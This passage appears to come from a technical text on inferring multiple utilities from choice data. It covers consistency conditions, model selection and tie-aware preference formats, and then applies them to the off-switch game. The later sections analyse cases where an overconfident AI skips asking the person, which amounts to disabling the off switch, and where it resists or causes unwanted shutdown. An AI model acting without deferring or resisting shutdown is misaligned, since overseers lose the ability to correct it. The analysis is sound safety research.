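The Chernoff, Expansion and Aizerman conditions compare choices from a menu with choices from a larger or smaller one, so we can't check any of them directly if every menu in a dataset has the same size. In the ellipse experiment, Benavoli and Azzimonti showed a student 160 menus of three ellipses, drawn at random from 50 images. The student never saw a menu of two, so we can't test Expansion directly with these data.

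The smallest useful design has four menus: {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. We can count violations as follows:

| Condition | Violation on these menus |
|---|---|
| Chernoff | Alice keeps an option from the menu of three but rejects it from a pair |
| Expansion | She keeps an option from both of its pairs but rejects it from the menu of three |
| Aizerman | She keeps only one option from the menu of three, but keeps another one from a pair that includes it |

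Alice can answer each of the three pairs in three ways and the full menu of three options in seven ways, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 possible patterns. Of these, 19 fit the Pareto rule, and only three more fit the pseudo-rational rule. In those three, she keeps both options from every pair but exactly two from the full menu. The other 167 fit neither rule. A violation of Expansion therefore supports the pseudo-rational rule only if Alice satisfies the other two conditions.

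Random menus are inefficient for finding this pattern. If Alice has two unrelated utilities, only one in six three-option menus contains a compromise option. A better method is to ask her about pairs first, then show her only the three-option menus for which she kept both options in every pair. If she has two utilities, they must rank those three options in opposite orders, so the middle option is always a compromise. A Pareto-rational Alice would keep it, while a pseudo-rational Alice would reject it.

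If Alice consistently rejects c from the full menu, the Pareto rule cannot fit her choices, however many utilities we use. If she keeps all three options, both rules can still fit, and we would prefer the rational likelihood only because it needs fewer utilities and lets us learn more from each rejection.

### Telling a violation from a slip

A Pareto-rational Alice who forgets to tick c produces the same pattern as a pseudo-rational one. In a separate paper, Dembo estimated people's error rates in a laboratory dataset of budget choices, and the middle half of participants had rates between 5% and 14.5%. If Alice drops c by mistake 14.5% of the time, showing her the full menu once gives a false violation at that same rate. Showing it five times and taking the majority answer lowers the rate to 2.4%, provided her slips are independent.

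People may also become more consistent as they repeat the menus. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, showed 308 people 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each and without feedback. The share who violated the Chernoff condition at least once fell from 62% in the first round to 33% in the fifth. An analyst who stopped after one round would have overestimated how many people break the condition persistently. Dohmen and Gerasimou did not test Expansion or Aizerman.

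Dohmen and Gerasimou pooled each participant's five picks from a menu into a chosen set, because participants picked at most one lottery each time. With the picks pooled, a single utility fitted all 75 decisions for 26% of participants, though for more than half of them it did so only because pooling allowed for ties.

Pooling is risky when we are looking for violations of Expansion, though. Suppose a Pareto-rational Alice would happily take any of a, b and c, and picks one at random each time. After five showings of each menu, there is about a 30% chance that her pooled picks include both options from every pair but only two from the full menu. After ten showings, the chance is still 5%. Slips cause the opposite problem, since a single mistaken pick adds an option to the chosen set. *Inferential Choice Theory* (Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva, 2021) developed statistical methods for inferring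 a chosen set from repeated picks. As Dohmen and Gerasimou describe it, this approach counts an option as chosen only if its probability of being picked passes a threshold.

Letting people tick several options avoids most of this, but which options they tick depends on the incentives. In the Paris experiment with paid tasks, Bouacida could identify the full chosen sets of only 18% of participants, and could set upper and lower limits on the sets of another 40%.

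The Houtman–Maks score, a common measure of inconsistency, is the smallest number of a person's answers we would have to delete for the rest to fit a rule. For the gift-card experiment with 50 menus, Gerasimou reports an average score of 10.8 when the rule is that all choices maximize a single utility. Among 10,000 simulated random choosers, the lowest score was 25.

If we calculated such scores for our two rules, the pseudo-rational rule could never score worse, because it can reproduce any choices that the Pareto rule can. To judge whether its advantage is larger than chance would produce, we could simulate Pareto-rational choosers who make slips at a realistic rate and see how large an advantage arises. We also shouldn't read a consistency score as an error rate, because Dembo shows that three measures often used this way are biased, not robust or not identified when choices contain errors.

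### Choosing the number of utilities

Benavoli and colleagues choose the number of utilities in each model by leave-one-out cross-validation. This method hides one menu, fits the model to the others, and records the log probability that the fitted model gives to the hidden choice. It repeats this for every menu and adds up the results to get a score. A utility that only helps to fit slips won't help to predict hidden choices, so the score should stop rising once the model has enough utilities.

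Done literally, this takes one fit per menu. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, improved an older shortcut that needs only one fit in total:

1. Draw many sets of utilities from the posterior based on all the menus.
2. To hide a menu, weight each draw by 1 divided by the likelihood of the choice from that menu. This cancels the choice's influence on the posterior.
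3. Take the weighted average of that likelihood over the draws.

For example, if a choice has probability 0.8 under one draw and 0.2 under another, the draws' weights are 1.25 and 5. The weighted average is 0.32, lower than the simple average of 0.5, because the weighting corrects for the choice having been used to fit the model.

But a draw with a likelihood of 0.001 has a weight of 1,000 and can outweigh the rest. Vehtari and colleagues therefore fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights and replace them with smoother values from the fitted curve. (This distribution is unrelated to the Pareto rule.) *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) advises against trusting the result for any observation where the curve's shape parameter, k̂, is above 0.7. In that case, we can hide that menu and refit the model. For models of 105 sets of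 protein data, the same paper puts exact cross-validation at 125 days, while the smoothed shortcut took less than a minute.

Benavoli and colleagues start with one utility and add more until the score stops improving. They rule out the better-known criteria AIC and BIC, which penalise a model for each parameter, because the number of parameters in their model grows with the data. In a simulation with two true utilities and menus of three, the scores were:

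| Utilities in the model | 50 menus | 150 menus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −882 | −3,213 |
| 2 | −34 | −69 |
| 3 | −42 | −80 |
| 4 | −50 | −91 |

The method correctly selects two utilities in both cases. With 50 menus, a score of −34 means that the model gives the hidden choices a geometric mean probability of about 0.51, compared with 0.43 for three utilities. A model with one utility gives probability zero to any chosen set with two members, so its score should be minus infinity, and −882 presumably reflects how the program handles zeros. The more informative comparison is between two utilities and three, whose scores differ by 8 points.

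On the five real datasets that each supplied three measured outputs as utilities, the method selected three utilities in all five repetitions. Benavoli and colleagues report the scores for one repetition, where the lead over the runner-up ranged from 2 to 20 points across the datasets. A lead of 2 deserves caution. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) finds that estimates of the uncertainty in such comparisons can be poor when models make similar predictions, when observations are few, or when the models are misspecified and the data contain outliers. The draws also came from a variational approximation, whereas the weights in step 2 assume draws from the exact posterior. *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) adapts the method to approximate posteriors.

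The Pareto rule generated the choices in all of these tests. If Alice breaks Expansion, adding utilities can't fix the rational likelihood, because it gives one round of choices from the four menus a probability of at most 1/4, however many utilities it uses. Its score would level off at roughly −1.4 per round, the logarithm of 1/4. A score that levels off this low may therefore mean that Alice breaks Expansion, but careless choices would also produce one, and we need the repeated menus to tell which explanation is right.

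To separate errors from multiple preferences, Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, instead jointly minimises the number of preferences and the number of unexplained choices. This makes the trade-off explicit, since adding a preference can always explain one more choice.

With the pseudo-rational likelihood (equation 5.9), an extra utility can also raise the raw leave-one-out score without improving the predictions, because the likelihood's total over all possible chosen sets can grow with the number of utilities. For three equally good options, this total rises from 0.75 with one utility to 1.51 with four.

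### Comparing the two rules fairly

Bayesian statisticians often compare models by their marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior:

p(data | rule) = ∫ p(data | u, rule) p(u) du

Comparing the two models by marginal likelihood unfairly favors the pseudo-rational one. For any given utilities, the pseudo-rational likelihood (equation 5.9) is never smaller than the rational likelihood, so its average over the same prior can't be smaller either. The pseudo-rational model therefore scores at least as high on every possible dataset, even one produced by a perfectly Pareto-rational chooser. Tuning σ and the kernel separately for each model doesn't help, because the pseudo-rational model does at least as well even at the rational model's best settings.

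This could not happen with two proper probability models. The probabilities of all possible datasets would add up to 1 under each model, so a model that gave some datasets a higher probability than the other model did would have to give others a lower one. *General Bayesian Loss Function Selection and the use of Improper Models* (2021) discusses a more extreme case, in which the total is infinite and the usual tools for model selection don't apply. Here the total is finite, so we can divide by it.

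For the menu a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.4, 0.4) with σ = 0.2, the correction looks like this:

| Chosen set | Rational | Equation 5.9 | Equation 5.9 divided by its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.488 |
| {a, b} | 0.045 | 0.997 | 0.511 |
| {a, c} | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| {b, c} | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Any single option | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.95 | 1.00 |

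If Alice keeps all three options, as the Pareto rule requires, the two original likelihoods are equal, and after the division the rational likelihood is about twice the pseudo-rational one. If she rejects c, the pseudo-rational likelihood is 22 times the rational one before the division and 11 times after it.

Over many menus, the correction can reverse the verdict. Suppose Alice sees 120 menus of three, each with new options, and makes no errors. The prior has two independent utilities and treats all rankings as equally likely. On the one menu in six with a compromise option, equation 5.9 gives the value 1 whether or not Alice keeps it. Averaging over the prior gives:

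| Options kept | Rational | Equation 5.9 | Equation 5.9 divided by its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two | 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/12 |
| Three | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Total | 1 | 7/6 | 1 |

A typical Pareto-rational Alice keeps one option from 40 menus, two from 60 and all three from 20. With these choices, the raw comparison favours the wrong model by (4/3)⁶⁰, or about 31 million to 1, while the corrected comparison favours the right one by about 100 to 1. A typical pseudo-rational Alice keeps one option from 40 menus and two from the other 80, and the corrected comparison favours the pseudo-rational model by about 230,000 to 1.

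In this example, the only evidence is how many options Alice keeps, and that number also depends on how many utilities she has and how closely they agree. We should therefore choose the number of utilities separately for each rule before comparing the rules. Menus that reuse the same options give better evidence, because we can see whether Alice keeps c when the other options change.

We can fit both models as usual and correct only their predictions for held-out menus, which avoids dividing by the total at every step of the fitting. For each posterior draw, we calculate the likelihoods of all seven possible chosen sets, divide each by their sum, and then average over the draws. This gives a proper probability under each model for the set Alice chose, and we can compare the models by summing the logarithms of these probabilities over the held-out menus.

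### Simulating choices from the fitted model

A model can win a comparison and still describe the chooser badly, because the comparison covers only the models that we thought to include. *Check yourself before you wreck yourself* (2018) describes a check for choice models that needs no rival:

1. Select a statistic and calculate it from the real choices.
2. Draw utilities from the posterior, simulate a choice from every menu, and calculate the same statistic. Repeat this many times.
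3. See whether the real value lies within the range of the simulated ones.

We can measure how often Alice keeps compromise options. We can't use the fitted utilities to decide which options are compromises, because the rational likelihood may have lowered a rejected compromise's utilities until it no longer looks like one. It is safer to use her choices from pairs and look at the options she keeps from both of the pairs that contain them.

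The following table does this for the pseudo-rational Alice who always keeps both options from a pair but only a and b from the full menu. The rational column uses the symmetric best fit for one showing of each menu. The last two columns use her true rankings with widely spaced utilities, and the final column uses the stricter factor, which requires every kept option to be best under some utility.

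| Statistic | Alice | Rational | Equation 5.9 divided by its total | With the stricter factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps c from a pair | 100% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeps c from {a, b, c} | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Keeps c, over all menus that include it | 67% | 64% | 83% | 67% |
| Rounds that show her exact pattern | 100% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

To see that the rational model fails, we have to separate the menus by size. The model predicts too few choices of c from pairs and too many from the full menu, and these errors nearly cancel in Alice's overall rate of choosing c. Over 20 rounds, Alice shows her pattern 20 times, whereas the rational model predicts about five.

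Equation 5.9 also fails the check, because it treats keeping and rejecting a compromise as equally likely. Its utilities are correct, but its predictions about c are no better than chance. That may be acceptable if we only want to learn what Alice values, but the stricter factor is better for predicting her choices from larger menus.

Passing the check doesn't prove that the utilities are right. The stricter model would also pass for the chooser described earlier who has only one utility but becomes less tolerant as the menu grows. The check is also easier to pass if we fit and test the model on the same choices, so it is better to hold some rounds back for testing.

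The ellipse experiment shows why high accuracy cannot replace these checks. The pseudo-rational model correctly sorted 84% of the held-out ellipses into kept and rejected, and Benavoli and Azzimonti attribute most of the errors to ellipses that were nearly tied. They did not report results for the rational likelihood. The student had two known criteria, how close an ellipse was to a circle and how well it lined up with the axes, so one could calculate both scores and count how often the student kept a true compromise. If the criteria were unrelated, about 27 of the 160 menus would contain one. With the right utilities, the wrong rule would therefore change the prediction for only about 27 of the 480 ellipses shown, less than 6%.

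## What follows for an AI system that acts on the preferences it has learned?

A program that only predicts Alice's choices can be wrong about her at little cost. If it acts for her, it also has to decide whether to trust its estimate or ask her first. Researchers study this decision with the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017 as the off-switch game. In it, an AI system tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what that utility is. The status quo is an option o, the AI has found a new option x, and it can do one of three things:

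- act, which means putting x into effect;
- do nothing, which leaves o in place;
- defer, which means proposing x to the person, who either lets the AI go ahead or switches it off and keeps o.

In their 2025 paper on this game, Benavoli and colleagues added the learning step. Before the AI decides, the person sends it a set of her choices, and it computes a posterior over her utility with a Gaussian process and the probit likelihood. Their example is a cook with a favourite risotto recipe and an AI that suggests a different amount of butter. For a person with one utility, they proved the following:

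| | The AI is certain of her utility | The AI is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Deferring is as good as the better of the other two actions | Deferring is always optimal |
| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on how uncertain the AI is and how often she errs |

An AI that is unsure whether x or o is better can only gain by asking a person who never errs, because she always picks the better one. But a person who makes mistakes will sometimes pick the worse one, so if the AI already knows which is better, following her answer can only do harm.

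Benavoli and colleagues interpret a decision not to defer as disabling the off switch. Within the game, though, an AI that is certain of an error-prone person's utility is right not to ask her. Under the game's assumptions, the AI has the correct prior, so if it is certain, it knows her utility exactly. In practice, the danger is an AI that is certain but wrong, which those assumptions rule out.

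They also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility, generated 30 noisy preferences from it and worked out the AI's best action using four methods. One method kept only the most probable utility, which they compare to using an ordinary neural network, and it never led the AI to defer. The other three kept the whole posterior or an approximation of it, and they led the AI to defer in some cases. The decisions from these three methods differed little. The first method's result follows from the theorem, because an AI that keeps only one utility calculates as if it were certain of it. The simulations therefore illustrate the theorem but don't test its assumptions.

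### How much is it worth to ask?

Suppose the AI's estimate of u(x) − u(o), the advantage of acting, follows a normal distribution with a positive mean m and standard deviation s. If Alice never errs, asking her instead of acting gains, on average,

s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. This is the average loss that she prevents by switching the AI off whenever x is in fact worse. With m = 0.5 and s = 1, the gain is 0.352 − 0.154, or about 0.198. With s = 0.2, it is about 0.0004.

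If Alice makes probit errors of size σ, the published formula for deferring simplifies to m·Φ(m/q) + (s²/q)·φ(m/q), where q = √(s² + σ²). Subtracting m, the value of acting, gives the gain from asking. For m = 0.5:

| Standard deviation of the estimate | Gain if Alice never errs | Gain if she errs with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | −0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.0004 | −0.142 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.154 |

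When Alice makes errors, asking her is worthwhile only if the standard deviation is above about 0.77. Any penalty for asking raises this threshold. Benavoli and colleagues show that if asking is penalised, an AI that has no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes. They conclude that a person who values the off switch should not penalise the AI for asking.

Suppose that x is worse than o by 0.5, but the AI has used the wrong choice rule and estimates that x is better by 0.5. If its posterior standard deviation is 1, it expects to gain 0.198 by asking an error-free Alice. If the standard deviation is 0.2, it expects to gain only 0.0004, so almost any drawback to asking is enough to make it act without asking, although asking would spare her a loss of 0.5. Collecting more choices makes this worse, because the posterior narrows around the wrong estimate. If the standard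 deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices, 25 times as many choices reduce it from 1 to 0.2.

This step is an inference from the formulas, not a published result. The proofs assume that the AI has the right prior, error model and choice rule, and Benavoli and colleagues leave the effect of the prior to future work. A narrow posterior does not completely remove the reason to ask, because the AI should still defer if Alice never errs and questions are free.

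A developer could guard against misplaced confidence by making the AI ask Alice about a random sample of its decisions, however confident it is. For proposals with an estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the AI should expect an error-free Alice to reject 0.6%. If she rejects 10%, something in the model is wrong.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes a shutdown safeguard that doesn't rely on learned values. If the training choices don't record whether Alice had given a shutdown command, the AI learns only whether she usually prefers it on or off. It may then resist a shutdown she wants or cause one she doesn't. The paper therefore has the AI rank actions first by whether they comply with the command and only then by the learned utility, so no gain on the task can outweigh compliance.

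### How accurate must the model of the person be?

A learner can infer nothing about a person's values from her behaviour unless it assumes something about how she chooses. Someone who always picks the best option by a utility u makes the same choices as someone who always picks the worst option by −u. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem. So every learner needs a model of how the person chooses, and no such model is exactly right.

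Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a small error in this model matters. They studied programs that infer a reward, which is a utility for what happens at each step of a task, from demonstrations of the task. They measured the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour that the program assumes, and they proved two results:

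- In the worst case, a tiny error can ruin the inference. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person who differs from the model as little as we like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible value.
- The expected squared error is at most 2/c times the average divergence if both the real and the assumed behaviour are strongly log-concave in the reward's parameters. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve. Halving the error in the model then halves the bound.

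The first result relies on an artificial person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Hong and colleagues consider the second result more relevant. Its bound depends on log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. They acknowledge that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition, and warn that relying on the bound in such a case could produce very bad inferences without anyone noticing.

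The bound does not cover the rational likelihood, which is not log-concave when there are several utilities. The divergence can also be large. In the four-option example with σ = 0.2, if Alice always rejects the compromise, the divergence for that menu is −log 0.012, or about 4.4. It grows without limit as σ shrinks.

Hong and colleagues also tested their optimistic result on a game in which players land a spacecraft. They trained a program to imitate ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. They then treated the imitation as the true human and moved the assumed model towards it in steps. The inferred reward improved as the assumed model got closer, and there was no sign that a small error in the model led to a terrible estimate of the reward. However, the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, which is much simpler to infer than several conflicting utilities.

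*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that irrational behaviour sometimes makes inference easier, provided that the program knows what kind of irrationality to expect. With the probit likelihood, for instance, Alice's errors reveal the sizes of the gaps between her utilities. The paper also found that inference suffered when the program assumed by default that everyone was noisily rational, and that this harm was much greater than the differences between the kinds of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A program that assumes she saw both will conclude that the larger reward is worth little more to her.

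A simple likelihood is good enough for many purposes. The rational and pseudo-rational likelihoods give the same results for pairs, and with the right utilities they would have differed on few predictions in the ellipse experiment. An AI that picks one item for a pseudo-rational Alice from a full menu does no harm by undervaluing a compromise, because she would reject it anyway. The error matters when the better options run out and the AI withholds something she would now keep, or when false confidence stops it from asking her.

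### Deferring to someone with several utilities

If Alice has several utilities, each of the AI's actions has one expected payoff per utility. Benavoli and colleagues compare these lists of payoffs by the Pareto rule or the pseudo-rational rule and obtain almost the same results as before:

- If she never errs, deferring is never dominated.
- If she errs and the AI is certain, deferring is always dominated.
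- If she errs and the AI is uncertain, the answer depends on the case.

They prove this only for cases where x dominates o or o dominates x, so the two choice rules agree. If the options are incomparable, they describe the AI as undecided.

In the follow-up paper on AI safety, Alice approves x only if it seems better to her than o on every utility, and otherwise keeps o. Under this convention, both of the general claims can fail when the options are incomparable.

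Suppose first that the AI knows that x has utilities (1, 0) and o has utilities (0, 1), and that Alice errs with σ = 1. She approves x with probability 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.13, so deferring to her has expected payoffs of 0.13 on the first utility and 0.87 on the second. Neither x nor o dominates deferring, but deferring isn't best on either utility, so it is a compromise option. The Pareto rule therefore permits the AI to defer even though it already knows the utilities, while the pseudo-rational rule doesn't.

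In the second case, Alice never errs but the AI is uncertain. It gives equal probability to two possibilities. Either x is better than o by 3 on taste and worse by 1 on softness, or x is better by 3 on softness and worse by 1 on taste. Alice knows which is true, but x doesn't dominate o in either case, so she would keep o. Deferring to her therefore gains nothing, while acting gains an average of 1 on each utility. Acting dominates deferring under both rules, so the AI would implement x even though Alice was certain to reject it.

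Benavoli and colleagues expect an AI to defer more often when it has to learn several utilities, because they are harder to estimate and leave it more uncertain. But uncertainty can also make an AI defer less often, as in the second example, where averaging over two possible trade-offs makes both disappear.

### When a forced choice looks like a mistake

The follow-up paper also argues that people who have to choose between incomparable options will seem irrational to a program that learns from their choices. In its example, a person has two utilities and makes no mistakes. When she has to pick one of two incomparable options, she gives the first utility a weight w and the second 1 − w, and takes the option with the higher total. She can't apply exactly the same weight every time, so w varies between choices. It follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and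 1, with mean t and strength n. The distribution gets narrower as n grows.

Let d₁ and d₂ be the leads of x over y on the two utilities. For large n, the beta distribution is close to a normal one, and the probability that she picks x is approximately

Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ), where τ = √(t(1 − t)/n)

This is a probit likelihood for a single utility, the weighted average of her two, except that the error is larger for pairs on which the two utilities disagree.

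Suppose Alice's weight on taste averages 0.55 and n is 25. Almond scores 6 higher than banana on taste and 6 lower on softness, so she picks almond whenever that weight is above one half, which happens about 69% of the time. She always picks almond over date, because almond is better on both.

A program that assumes one utility will interpret these choices as a preference for almond over banana with a 31% error rate. Suppose it has the exact average utility, in which almond leads by 0.6. It calculates that asking Alice is worth 0.69 × 0.6, or about 0.4, while choosing almond itself is worth 0.6. It therefore treats her conflict between taste and softness as a reason not to ask her, although neither of her answers was a mistake.

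The proof assumes that Alice has two utilities, combines them by weighting, and draws a new weight for each choice from a narrow distribution. The weight has to vary, because if Alice always used a weight of exactly 0.55, her choices would fit a single utility perfectly and she would look fully rational. Other ways of resolving conflicts, such as picking at random among undominated options, also produce reversals, according to the paper.

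People who judge the outputs of language models often reverse their judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all pairs were equally hard and the two answers were independent, we would expect this rate from people who choose their usual favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. We can't tell from this rate whether they were careless, had changed their minds or were torn between criteria.

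### Feedback formats that allow other answers

Some formats for collecting training data let people answer without stating a preference. People in the three-day test could say that two responses were "about the same", and reviewers in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could answer "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". The follow-up paper is therefore too sweeping when it concludes that current alignment methods are flawed from the start because the people who provide the data generally have to state a preference. But "Both bad / cannot judge" was for responses that were wrong, malformed or impossible to judge reliably, and reviewers had to put correctness first. Neither format has an answer for "each is better in a different way".

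Other formats are designed to measure how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes several of these, including a slider and a method in which people say which of two comparisons is easier. They help separate clear preferences from weak ones, but someone who is torn between two good responses may put the slider in the middle, just like someone who doesn't care. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that preference models at best compress many dimensions of reward into a single number.

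Developers often discard pairs without a clear winner. The developers of Llama 3, for example, left out pairs of similar responses when they used direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. If Alice's incomparable pairs are missing, any weighted average of her utilities fits the remaining pairs, because a dominating option always has the higher average. The prior or the training method then determines the weights, and the program has no evidence in the data that Alice is torn.

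Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, keep the tied pairs and change the likelihood instead. In one version, a response wins only if its reward, with random error added, exceeds the other's by more than a threshold. Otherwise, the pair is a tie. Adding tied pairs made translations and summaries worse under the standard method but not under the new versions. However, the ties came from nearly equal automatic scores, so the experiments did not test how the method handles people who can't decide.

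Under this model, a tie means that two rewards are close, which is wrong if the options are incomparable. Alice would report ties between almond and banana and between banana and date, but she prefers almond to date. Chen and colleagues use a threshold at which equal options tie half the time, and with it the model gives these three answers a joint probability of at most 0.12. A higher threshold would fit better, but only by placing banana's reward between the other two, which Alice never implied.

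*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* separates the two cases by allowing four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. It gives each answer a score and makes the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The score for "incomparable" rises with the spread of the leads across the utilities. For one permitted setting with two utilities, the probabilities are:

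| Leads of the first option | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 3 and −3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

The extra answer makes the model harder to fit. The paper proves that with two or more utilities, no model that behaves sensibly for very large and very small leads can have a convex loss, meaning one without separate valleys where the fitting can get stuck. In the table, "incomparable" is very likely when the leads are 3 and −3, equally likely when they are −3 and 3, and unlikely at the midpoint, where both are zero. The loss for that answer is therefore low at both ends and high in the middle, which is impossible for a convex function. The method also assumes that the developer knows how many criteria the person has and has told her what they are.
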